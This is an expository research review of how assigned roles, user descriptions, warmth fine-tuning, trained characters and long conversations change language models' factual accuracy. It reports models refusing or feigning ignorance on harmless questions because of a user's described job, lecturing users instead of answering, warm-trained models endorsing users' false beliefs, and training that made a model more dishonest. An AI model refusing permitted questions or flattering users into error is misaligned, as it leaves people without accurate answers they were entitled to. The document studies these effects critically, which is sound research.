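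Answers given in a role should be scored separately for truth and for fit with the role. A wrong answer is a correct performance if the user asked for the role and the role implies the error. If nothing in the role implies the error, it is either a bias or an accident, and repeated trials can show which. Exaggerated warnings about statins may fit the bitter ex-doctor, but a wrong answer about the capital of France would not. Neither score shows whether the model could still produce the truth, so playing ignorance perfectly is not evidence of an access effect.

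Luz de Araujo and colleagues distinguish between persona details that should affect a model's score and those that should not. They want names and colours to have no effect, but they want a persona with little education to score lower than a graduate persona, which they call fidelity. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, scores rose with the stated level of education in 51 to 88% of tasks. Most smaller models showed no significant relationship.

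The differences were small. Each step up in education added an average of 0.7 percentage points to accuracy, so the five steps from "uneducated" to graduate level would add about 3.5. A real person without schooling would get most of the test's university-level physics questions wrong, so these models imitated uneducated people poorly. This is also weak evidence against a simple version of the mixture account, in which a model should answer as an unreliable speaker once the prompt describes one.

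Social identities are different, because a person's religion or disability gives no reason to expect wrong answers about chemistry. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) assigned models 19 identities based on race, gender, religion, disability and political affiliation, and tested them on 24 sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. It found a notable drop in performance across these personas. The study averaged results over three wordings of the instruction, so the drop is unlikely to come from one badly chosen phrase.

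### Roles with a stake in the answer

A role can also give a model a reason to prefer one conclusion. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), which examines how legal roles affect models' summaries, reviews evidence that human lawyers and other legal actors find evidence more credible when it favours their side. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, which means searching for and weighing evidence in ways that support a conclusion one wants.

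A defence lawyer's summary should emphasise the facts that help the client, much as participants who read from a burglar's viewpoint in the viewpoint experiments remembered the unlocked door. This is a selection effect, and anyone who asks for a defence lawyer's summary presumably wants it. The same slant in a judge's summary would be a bias, because a judge is supposed to be impartial. Neither role would justify changing the date of the crime.

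Political roles are harder to assess. A model playing a loyal party member might reject good evidence because many party members would, and that could be an accurate portrayal or a caricature. A truth score alone can't distinguish the two, so a researcher has to compare the model with real party members who have seen the same evidence.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, made this kind of comparison, mainly for models without a role. They repeated four political experiments that had involved 8,558 people, giving ten models the same texts and asking for ratings on the same scales. In one of the original experiments, participants read about an energy law, and those told that they would later have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position.

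They then measured how closely each model's average ratings followed the human averages across experimental conditions, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Several models skipped too many questions for a fair comparison. Of the 22 remaining correlations, three were significantly positive, and the highest was 0.53. Each experiment had only 12 to 26 conditions, so the tests could easily have missed moderate similarities. Still, the results give little evidence that a prompt which makes people partisan does the same to a model with no assigned side.

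Adding a role may change this. Pate and colleagues cite Dash and colleagues (2025), who found that assigning models traits such as political affiliation or gender biases them in ways similar to motivated reasoning. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) also cites evidence that models given different demographic roles differ in how readily they accept misinformation. But when Pate and colleagues added demographic descriptions to one of their four experiments, which asked for opinions on fracking and carbon nanotubes, the results still didn't resemble the human ones. How well a model copies human opinions doesn't necessarily show whether it judges factual evidence in a partisan way.

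### When the user describes themselves

Users who mention their job are describing themselves, not assigning the model a role. The description may reasonably make the answer simpler or more technical, but it shouldn't affect whether the answer is true. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Who's Asking?* by putting a one-sentence description of the user before each question to six models, including three versions of Claude. Some descriptions fitted the question, such as a trainee chronobiologist asking where a pioneer of the field had studied. They picked others at random from a large collection, so an aspiring shipbroker might ask the same question.

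They used five sets of questions and removed any question that a pair of classifiers judged subjective. A system prompt told the models to act as an objective question-answering assistant. Unrelated users significantly lowered the accuracy of all six models on only one set, PubMedQA, which asks yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research findings.

| PubMedQA accuracy | No description | Related user | Unrelated user |
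|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2% | 47.6%* | 18.1%* |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.0% | 48.2%* | 36.0%* |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1%* |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0% | 46.3% | 39.9%* |
| Llama 4 | 49.4% | 50.8% | 45.1%* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1% | 47.8%* | 41.8%* |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the score without a description. Sonnet 3's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points, or 55% of its original value, and Akpinar and colleagues highlight the 55% figure. The other models lost 3 to 9 points.

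The asterisks come from McNemar's test, which suits this design because every model answers the same questions with and without a description. Let *b* be the number of questions that a model gets right only without the description, and *c* the number it gets right only with it. Questions with the same result both times don't count. The test computes

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the .05 level. In the earlier example, where a fearful sentence spoiled 40 answers and rescued 38, χ² is 4/78, or about 0.05. If it had rescued only 15, χ² would be 625/55, or about 11.4. The test can show that losses outnumber gains by more than chance would allow, but it can't show why an answer changed.

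Unrelated users significantly lowered accuracy in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and question set, and never raised it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, neither kind of description significantly changed any model's accuracy. On TriviaQA, Sonnet 3's accuracy fell from 88% to 60% with unrelated users, while that of the other five models changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

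Descriptions of related users significantly improved accuracy in four of the same 30 combinations and significantly reduced it in two. The gains may come from extra information in the description. For example, saying that the user studies the history of biological rhythms suggests roughly who Jürgen Aschoff was, which could help a model recall his university. If the description works as a retrieval cue in this way, any mention of the topic might help as much as describing the user.

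### Refusals, lectures and lost facts

Sonnet 3 scored 18% on PubMedQA, well below the 33% expected from guessing randomly among yes, no and maybe. Ignorance alone wouldn't produce a score that low, so the model must often have failed to commit to an answer, or answered "maybe" too often. If it was still right 40% of the time when it answered, it would have to leave 55% of the questions unanswered to score 18%.

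Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which describing a user unrelated to the question changed whether the answer was correct. One researcher and another Claude model sorted the responses into overlapping types. In 868 cases, the model said it didn't know something, although it had answered many of the same questions without the description. In 565, it said the question didn't fit the user, and in 206 it refused to answer for that reason. In 229, it withheld knowledge because of the user's presumed intentions.

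When a user described as a professional swimmer from Colombia asked who invented the hovercraft, the model replied that the question did not seem related to the user's background and that it had no relevant knowledge. Another user, a skilled safecracker, asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli (Greece), and the model declined to help with illegal activities. In 35 cases, the model took on the user's identity. For example, when an orthodontist asked which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge, the model answered that its own knowledge focused on dentistry.

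Akpinar and colleagues call the first group "knowledge access alterations", but a model that claims ignorance may still be able to produce the fact. It may be imitating someone who doesn't know, or it may have learned in training to decline questions that seem out of place. The orthodontist case resembles the ancient Roman's confusion, except that nobody asked the model to play a role. Asking for the answer again, with the description still in place, would help distinguish these possibilities from a real change in access to knowledge.

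Instructing the models to be objective reduced the harm to accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult short questions, descriptions of unrelated users changed Sonnet 3's accuracy by 89% of its original level without the instruction and by 58% with it. For Sonnet 3.5, the change shrank from 22% to 0.3%. This is further evidence that instructions don't simply compete with recall, since adding one here helped preserve accuracy.

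Three Claude models also answered users with particular attitudes or levels of education. Some descriptions hurt even the strongest of the three:

| Accuracy | No description | Sceptical user | Credulous user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3, TriviaQA | 87.6% | 78.3% | 49.4% |
| Sonnet 3.5, TriviaQA | 92.8% | 91.2% | 92.3% |
| Sonnet 3.5, SimpleQA | 31.5% | 16.0% | 14.5% |
| Sonnet 3.5, PubMedQA | 53.2% | 39.7% | 41.4% |

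Sonnet 3 often lectured users described as credulous on critical thinking instead of answering the question. Sonnet 3.5 largely stopped doing this, yet its SimpleQA score halved whether the user was described as a sceptic or a believer. It seems unlikely that opposite attitudes would impair recall of the same facts. Both descriptions mention verification, since a typical sceptic demands primary sources and a typical believer accepts information without checking sources or dates. This may make the model reluctant to commit to an answer about an obscure fact. Testing this would require checking whether its answers hedged or gave a wrong name.

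The reading-level results raise a question of fairness. On PubMedQA, Sonnet 3 was right 41% of the time for users with an advanced reading level and 31% of the time for users with the most basic level. Akpinar and colleagues found that the Sonnet models often gave less able readers wrong answers or steered them towards simpler material. It makes sense to use shorter words and more examples for a child, but not to answer yes-or-no questions less accurately, since a child can understand either answer.

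These comparisons are weaker because each model wrote most of its own user descriptions. Two models may therefore have faced quite different sceptics, and the wording may explain some of the difference between their results. Zheng and colleagues described the listener with a fixed phrase and found no such harm. Prompts such as "You are talking to a fireman" did slightly better than those such as "You are a fireman".

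### How far an attribute's influence carries

A researcher who finds that a sceptical user lowers accuracy may want to know whether the same thing will happen with new questions, another model or a fuller description. Zhou and colleagues tested this for 57 attributes, such as age, job and tolerance for risk, in their experiments on opinions and judgments. They measured the model's preference between two answers, A and B, as

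z = log P(A) − log P(B)

and an attribute's effect as the change it causes in *z*.

These effects were partly predictable within a model. Zhou and colleagues compared models before and after their training for conversation to see how it changed each attribute's effect. In OLMo-3, the first stage of training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three kinds of task. A rule with a separate multiplier for each combination, fitted on 181 questions, predicted the effects on 45 new ones slightly better than a single multiplier did. The typical error fell from 1.05 to 1.01 on the scale of *z*.

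When Zhou and colleagues added one trait to a detailed description of a person, the trait had only 2 to 10% of the effect it had alone. Suppose that a taste for risk, mentioned by itself, raises *z* from 0 to 1, which takes the probability of answer A from 50% to 73%. With 5% of that effect, the probability would be about 51%. Zhou and colleagues tested models without conversational training, and they couldn't separate how much of the reduction came from the other traits and how much from the longer prompt.

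They also used American survey data to check whether attributes moved answers in the right direction. When two groups of people differed on a question, the models got the direction of the difference right 57 to 70% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and two halves of the human sample agreed with each other 95% of the time. A model's answers can therefore change a lot in response to a description and still change in the wrong direction.

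None of these experiments measured whether a description affects a model's answers about unrelated facts. The tests with names, colours and unrelated users are better evidence on this question and show that it can, but almost all of them gave the detail in a single sentence on its own. If factual answers behave like opinions, the same details might have far less effect in an assistant that holds a long profile of its user, where "professional swimmer" is one line among many.

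## Training a model to be warm or to take on a character

The effects of fine-tuning persist across prompts, so a model trained to sound warm will tend to sound warm to everyone, including people who only want to know a date or a drug dose. If its accuracy falls, the training may have damaged its stored facts or only changed the way it talks.

### Five models trained for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 conversations between real users and ChatGPT from the public ShareGPT collection. GPT-4o rewrote all 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the warm replies, with two passes through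 the data.

To check that the training had worked, they used GPT-2, an early small model, to compute whether a reply was more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer. The human ratings are the better evidence, because Shi and colleagues later found that the reply people considered more empathetic had the higher GPT-2 score in only 31% of pairs.

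Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, and on 125 prompts from MASK that invite disinformation, such as conspiracy theories. They reworded the medical exam questions from MedQA as a relative might ask them ("My brother, a 15-year-old..."). The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

| Test | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
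|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 points |
| Disinformation | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 points |

The study's summary gives a rise in the error rate of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is more than the average for any of these tests. Figures that high can only come from particular models, or from questions with an added emotion or false belief. For plain questions, the overall estimate of 7.4 points is the better figure. It comes from a logistic regression with a coefficient of 0.4266, which means the training multiplied the odds of an error by an estimated 1.53 (*e* to the power of 0.4266). A model that was wrong 20% of the time would be wrong about 28% of the time after training, while one that was wrong 4% of the time would only go up to about 6%.

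Refusals can't explain the rise, because Ibrahim and colleagues excluded them, except on the disinformation prompts, where they counted a refusal as correct. But a reply that comforts the user without answering the question may not look like a refusal, and it would probably count as an error.

They also added a first-person statement to each question, in which the user expressed an emotion, described a relationship with the model or said how much was at stake. The gap between the warm models and the originals was 7.4 points without a statement, 8.9 when the user expressed an emotion and 11.9 when that emotion was sadness. The 8.9 figure is an average over sadness, anger and happiness, so anger and happiness must average about 7.4, the same as without a statement. The gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

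Warm models were also about 40% more likely to go along with a user's false belief. The researchers tested this by adding a wrong answer to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The gap between warm and original models was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. In one example, a user who is "feeling down about everything lately" suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and says the user is right.

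If a model answers "Paris" to the plain question but "London" when the user suggests London, it can still recall the fact, so the error is an assertion effect. Errors on plain questions need another explanation, because the user hasn't suggested an answer for the model to agree with.

### Four checks on the cause

Ibrahim and colleagues first tested whether warmth training had harmed the models' general abilities. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test, and on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. These results are evidence against a widespread loss of knowledge in the four larger models. However, MMLU asks only for one of four letters, which leaves little room for warmth and is easier than answering without options. Asking the warm models the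 same medical questions with and without options would be a fairer test of whether they still knew the facts.

They then added answer length to the regression, which reduced the effect of warmth from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Warm answers averaged 734 characters and the original models' answers 877. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 0.32 points fewer errors, so the difference of 143 characters corresponds to about half a point.

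In the most important check, the researchers rewrote the same replies in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. If fine-tuning on these conversations reduced accuracy by itself, the cold models should have got worse too. Qwen-32b and GPT-4o stayed close to their original accuracy, and Llama-70b improved slightly. Across the kinds of question, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons.

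The evidence from GPT-4o is weaker than that from the other two. Ibrahim and colleagues trained the cold and warm versions of each open model with identical settings, but cold training made GPT-4o unstable, so they used a lower learning rate for it (a multiplier of 0.1, against 0.25 for the warm version). A lower learning rate may do less damage whatever the tone of the training.

Finally, they gave the same three models the warmth instructions as a system prompt, without any training. Accuracy fell again, though by less and not as consistently. It fell most when the user stated a false belief, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. A prompt can't damage stored facts, so at least some of the accuracy lost to warmth must come from how the model uses them.

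Shi and colleagues tried a similar prompt on two other models. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 66% to 69%. Llama's score on open medical questions fell from 43% to 22%, while its arithmetic score rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt gave it some structure to follow. GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score did not fall when the prompt reserved warmth for emotional subjects. But exact-match scoring may have penalised the chattier answers for their wording.

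### The same conversations without the warmth

Shi and colleagues argue that the training data caused much of the loss in reliability. They were replying to the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), in which the check with cold training covered only two models. ShareGPT consists of long, varied conversations, while the tests mostly consist of single questions that need a precise answer. Training on such conversations might make a model worse at the tests whatever its tone. Cold training doesn't settle this, since a cold style also changes the original replies.

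They therefore fine-tuned three models, each with about eight billion weights, on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. The "no-tone" version used the original replies, and the "warm" version used replies rewritten with the earlier study's instructions. The table shows the share of correct answers to 500 TriviaQA questions.

| | Before training | No-tone | Warm | Change from training alone | Further change with warmth |
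|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 64% | 60% | −2 | −4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 49% | 45% | −5 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 49% | 35% | 44% | −14 | +9 |

Training without any change of tone lowered all three models' scores. Adding warmth lowered them by another four points in Llama and Qwen, but in DeepSeek it reversed most of the loss from no-tone training. Shi and colleagues say in their summary that "Warmth is not the root cause", which fits DeepSeek but fits Llama poorly, since warmth accounts for two thirds of Llama's loss.

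A four-point drop is a net loss of 20 correct answers out of 500. By McNemar's test, that is significant only if fewer than about 104 answers changed between right and wrong from one version to the other. DeepSeek's nine-point gain would be significant however many changed. But the test accounts only for chance in the choice of questions, and two runs of the same training can also give different results. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), models' preferences for particular animals shifted irregularly even after training on data with no intended preference. Shi and colleagues give only one score for each version, so a four-point gap could be partly due to chance variation in training.

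Scoring by exact match may also contribute to such losses, but it probably doesn't fully explain them, because Ibrahim and colleagues still found 4.9 more errors per 100 on TriviaQA when a model judged the answers by meaning.

The other factual tests support Shi and colleagues. On TruthfulQA, Llama's score fell from 74% to 65% after either no-tone or warm training. Qwen's fell from 82% to 73% after no-tone training and to 76% after warm training. DeepSeek's fell three points after no-tone training and two after warm training. On MedQA, the warm and no-tone versions of each model scored within a point of each other. The earlier study found the largest losses of accuracy from warmth on these two tests, but its models answered in their own words, while Shi and colleagues used multiple choice.

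Their results say much less about false agreement. On their test of sycophancy, users state an opinion on philosophy, politics or language research, and the model picks from a list of answers. Before any training, the three models already agreed with the user between 94% and 96% of the time. Warmth could hardly have raised that figure. These are also matters of opinion, whereas the earlier study asked whether a model would give up a fact. Nor did Shi and colleagues add sad statements to questions for the no-tone and warm ShareGPT models, so they didn't test the finding that warmth costs most when the user is sad. (Their EMOFACT benchmark used models with different training.)

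Shi and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of warmth for another reason. On ten of the eleven tests, Llama's scores before training match its scores with a system prompt that asks for accuracy and tells it to avoid emotional language. If they also used that prompt for the warm models, it may have suppressed some of what the models learned in training. It can't have suppressed everything, because the warm version of Llama still scored much higher for empathy on counselling questions, at 4.28 out of 5 against 3.47 before training.

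### An experiment that would decide between them

A little algebra helps to compare the controls. Let *D* be the change in accuracy from training on the conversations with their tone unchanged, *W* the further change from making them warm, and *C* the further change from making them cold. Ibrahim and colleagues measured *D + W*, about −7 points on average, and *D + C*, which was close to zero for Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. Two very different sets of values fit:

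- *D* = 0, *C* = 0 and *W* = −7, so the training is harmless and warmth does all the damage;
- *D* = −5, *C* = +5 and *W* = −2, so the training does most of the damage and a cold style repairs it.

The second set requires coldness to offset the harm from the training almost exactly in two different models, which would be something of a coincidence but is possible. Llama-70b became slightly more accurate after cold training, so *D* or *C* must be positive for that model, and a habit of direct answers is more likely to have helped than old ChatGPT conversations. In either case, warm training led to lower accuracy than cold training on the same conversations, so a mismatch between the conversations and the tests can't be the only cause.

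Shi and colleagues measured *D* and *W* separately, which the earlier study did not do, but they used only small models and trained them more heavily. They used about five times as many conversations, counting repeats, and twice the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for the open models. The smaller models and the heavier training could each make *D* larger. In the earlier study, too, only the smallest model, Llama-8b, scored lower on MMLU. Llama-8b is the only model both groups trained, but it isn't one of the three that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold, so no model has been through all the controls.

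Neither study controlled for the effects of rewriting. In both, a second model had rewritten the warm replies and might have tidied or corrected them, while the no-tone replies were ChatGPT's originals, mistakes included. This could be why DeepSeek did better after warm training than after no-tone training. DeepSeek also normally reasons before it answers, and training on replies without reasoning may have made it less likely to do so. Its arithmetic score fell from 82% to 55% after no-tone training. Since reasoning helps models recall facts, less reasoning might lower a TriviaQA score even if the model had not lost the facts.

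A joint experiment would train Llama-3.1-8B and a larger model, such as Llama-70b, on four versions of the same conversations: the original replies, a paraphrase that keeps the tone, a warm rewrite and a cold rewrite. One model would write the paraphrase and both rewrites, and training on each version would be repeated several times with identical settings. The trained models would then answer the same questions, asked either plainly, with a sad statement or with a false belief, and the answers would be marked both by exact match and by meaning.

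If training on the paraphrase lowered accuracy as much as training on the warm rewrite, the training data would be the cause. Warmth would be the cause if the warm model became less accurate than the untrained model but the paraphrased model did not. The existing results make a mixture more likely, with *D* larger in small models and *W* larger when the user is sad or mistaken. Testing the paraphrased models would also show whether a user's sadness lowers accuracy more after warmth training than after any other fine-tuning.

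### Warm models that still disagree

Even if training a model to be warm makes it agree too readily, warmth and excessive agreement may be separable. Shi and colleagues built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled their tests more closely, with questions on subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. GPT-4o answered every question twice, once in a warm tone and once in a tone suited to the question: direct for mathematics, firm for users who were wrong, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

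This time, warm training left the TriviaQA scores of Llama and DeepSeek unchanged and lowered Qwen's by three points. Shi and colleagues take this as further evidence that the mismatch with ShareGPT caused the earlier losses. But the new set also had less than a third as many examples, and GPT-4o wrote the answers, so the amount and source of the data changed along with its subject matter.

Tone mattered more for honesty. On MASK, warm training on the new set lowered the score of all three models:

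| Honesty score on MASK | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The two trained versions of each model learned from answers to the same questions by the same writer, so the difference between them is good evidence that tone can change what a model asserts. This doesn't show that warmth always makes a model less honest, since the warm versions in the ShareGPT experiment scored higher on MASK than the no-tone versions in all three families. The difference between the two trained versions may come more from the firm answers, which give a model practice in telling users they are wrong.

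In a separate trial, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. Here the score was mainly for empathy. The model's TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29% and its MASK score from 26% to 20%. They ran this once and didn't train a comparison model rewarded for something other than empathy, so the cause is again uncertain.

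Prompts give the most encouraging results, and these come from much newer models. In *FIGS* (2026), a system prompt that combined warmth with firm rules about holding a position under pressure reduced sycophancy from 27% to 8% in GPT-6 Astra and from 64% to 25% in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sycophancy fell by about half or more in two other models. None of the four became worse at acknowledging users' feelings. A strictly factual prompt reduced sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 percentage points, but the models then failed to give appropriate support in 8 to 42% of cases. These tests measure agreement, so they don't show whether the warm and firm prompt affects recall when the user holds no false belief.

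### Bird names and the nineteenth century

Warmth training uses many examples of the character the model should adopt. Training can also produce a character that the examples never mention. In an experiment published in December 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model on outdated bird names, and it then gave the number of US states as 38.

The answer 38 is a revealing mistake because the United States had 38 states from 1876 to 1889. If the model had merely lost the number 50, there would be no particular reason for it to give a number that was correct in 1880. To answer 38, it has to connect old bird names with a period and that period with the number of states, and both connections must come from its earlier training. The mixture account easily explains this as a shift of weight towards a nineteenth-century writer.

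The error alone doesn't show that the model could still produce the modern number. There are several ways to find out:

- **Ask the same question repeatedly.** If the model says 38 on some attempts and 50 on others, it hasn't lost the modern fact.
- **Change the context.** A prompt can give today's date and ask for the present number of states. A correct answer would mean that the trained character had been hiding the fact.
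- **Compare kinds of fact.** General damage should also affect facts that haven't changed since 1880, such as the author of *Hamlet*. A period character should go wrong mainly where the truth has changed or the knowledge is newer.
- **Train another copy on modern bird names.** Any loss that both copies share comes from the training itself, just as in the no-tone control for warmth.

Later work makes it unlikely that the effect was specific to one model or one list of birds. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to look for ordinary-seeming sets of about 150 questions and answers that would give a model one of eight unexpected traits, including a nineteenth-century persona. The search used Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. A judge model scored answers to questions such as "What year is it?" for how clearly they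 suggested the period.

Ye and colleagues then trained five other models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on the training sets they had found. Of the sets that produced a nineteenth-century persona in the original model, 85% also did so significantly in all five others. The search had not used these five models, so a lucky choice of training sets can't explain the result. This replicates the general effect with new data, rather than the bird-name experiment itself.

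The effect is also less reliable than a single striking answer suggests. Across all eight traits, the trained models often showed the intended behaviour only modestly more than before training. Some training sets failed to produce it when Ye and colleagues repeated the training, and they note that Betley and colleagues had seen similar instability. Most sets produced more than one of the traits, which fits poorly with the idea that each set instils a single well-defined character. The judge scored whether an answer sounded like the nineteenth century, so a high score doesn't show whether the model has lost modern facts or just isn't stating them.

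Prompting offers indirect evidence that a model keeps its factual knowledge when it takes on a character. *Chronologic* (2026) reports that when GPT-6 is told to write something from 1884, a judge trained to date texts usually dates the result to within four years of 1884. A convincing period voice therefore doesn't require a loss of modern knowledge. But period instructions don't always have a visible effect. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), a model wrote fiction as if in a given year between 2005 and 2016, and the results were no more similar to each other than to chapters written without a date. Literary style may change too little in a decade for this to be a sensitive test. The same paper cites an argument that only a model trained from the start on text from one period can be relied on to stay within it.

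A trained character also shows more strongly on some subjects than on others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studies models that become broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of bad examples. For each test question, the researchers measured how far the original model's internal activations were from those for the training questions. The further away a question was, the less malicious the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over twelve settings. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when models were trained to give unsafe advice or to flatter, the strength of the character on its training topic often predicted its strength on other topics.

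If period characters behave the same way, a model trained on old bird names should answer as if it were in the past more often when asked about natural history than when asked about computer programming. Testing with only a few questions could then overestimate or underestimate how many facts the training has affected, depending on how closely the questions relate to birds.

Such side effects can also reach models in public use. Ye and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that training data on business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which was discovered only after the model's release. They asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read training sets from the team's collection and predict their effects. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One set of everyday questions unrelated to distress produced a model that answered criticism with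 a string of apologies. A developer who checks training data for emotional language could therefore miss that it will give the model an emotional character.

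## Persona drift in long conversations and how the model represents truth

A model's persona can also shift during a conversation, without any change to its weights. In the mixture account, the conversation can change which speaker the model continues as, and therefore what it states as true. Researchers have measured persona shifts in models' writing and internal activations, but have seldom tested factual accuracy at the same time.

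### Drift in what a model writes

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions in which people had worked with AI agents, mostly on software. To measure drift without disturbing a session, they copied it at some point, asked the copy an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?" and then discarded the copy. A model might reply that it has no preferences in a fresh chat, but choose Python after hours of debugging. Another model graded each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like).

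Any long text might change how a model replies, so Ding and colleagues also asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. They define

drift gap = mean score after filler − mean score after the real session

In one representative session, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.3 points. The gap was often there at the earliest point measured, rather than developing slowly as the word "drift" suggests. Text from unrelated sessions had a comparable effect, so the session's particular history was not the cause.

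Ding and colleagues define drift as a change in observable style, without assuming that anything deeper has changed. A model that starts naming a favourite language may still recall accurately how often statins cause muscle symptoms. But drift could lower a factual score even if recall is unaffected. After real sessions, some models wrote much longer replies and broke simple format rules, such as an instruction to output a single command. Strict scoring could count those replies as wrong.

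An assigned character tends to drift in the opposite direction, back towards the model's default. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000, and continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually lost the characters' style and knowledge, and their answers became more like those of the same models without a role. This happened faster when users asked for practical help, such as planning a trip, than when they interviewed the character.

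This complicates any comparison of accuracy early and late in a conversation. If a role lowers accuracy, accuracy could recover as the role fades, but it could also fall as the conversation gets longer. In the practical conversations, the quality of answers to general instructions eventually fell both with and without a role, so the role can't fully explain the decline. A fair test therefore needs an equally long conversation with no role to compare against.

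### Stated beliefs after debate and reading

Long conversations can change a model's stated opinions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, had them debate or read about the subject, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed 55% of its answers after debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model. On political questions, it changed 14% after reading long texts and 2% after doing its own web research, while Grok 4 changed 27% after reading.

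None of these questions has an agreed factual answer, so the changes aren't errors of recall. A model that changes its answer to a moral dilemma after being given a good argument may be doing what it should. Some answers will also have changed by chance, but chance wouldn't explain why reading a text generally moved the answers towards its politics.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether models changed their answers because of relevant information in the texts. They blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences most closely related to each question, which should weaken the effect if that information caused it. With conservative texts, Grok 4's shift on the ten topics in this test was 90% before the removal and 83 to 90% after it. The researchers conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than specific information in it.

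That conclusion may be too strong. The texts could run to 80,000 words, and removing 200 sentences from a book that argues for one side on every page would leave its argument intact. With three texts and ten topics, the difference between 83% and 90% is also only two answers. The result still raises the possibility that a long, one-sided conversation about medicine influences answers to medical questions it never discussed.

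### The assistant axis

Measurements inside a model can show how far it has moved from its usual character even when its wording shows little sign of the change. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked the same 240 questions in every role. They then averaged the model's activations over its answers in each role, and separately over its answers in its default character.

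The *assistant axis* is the average activation for the default character minus the average activation over all the roles. Like a steering vector, it is a direction in activation space. If *h* is an activation and *v* is the axis scaled to length one, the projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment. Reviewers and consultants are near the assistant end, and ghosts and bards are near the other. A statistical search for the main way the roles differ, which did not use this subtraction, found a similar direction in all three models.

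The axis measures distance from the assistant, not honesty or knowledge. Angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gives more harmful answers. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a scale and does not treat it as the one true assistant direction. It also identifies internal features that are almost inactive when a model answers as the assistant, more active in role-play and most active in stories. Role-play may therefore rely partly on the same mechanisms as fiction.

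Lu and colleagues tested which conversations move a model along the axis by having other models play the users. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept them near it. Emotional disclosures and demands to describe their inner experience moved them away, so a frightened patient could cause drift without trying to.

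Where a reply fell on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. A statistical model that used only the content of that message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. A few practical questions can bring a language model back to the assistant's usual range. After one model had played an insider trader, it answered several ordinary requests for explanations, returned to that range, and began to refuse some harmful questions again.

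Lu and colleagues did not measure whether drift makes factual answers less accurate. They did use 1,400 questions from MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but only to test a method for preventing drift. This method, called activation capping, replaces *h* with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

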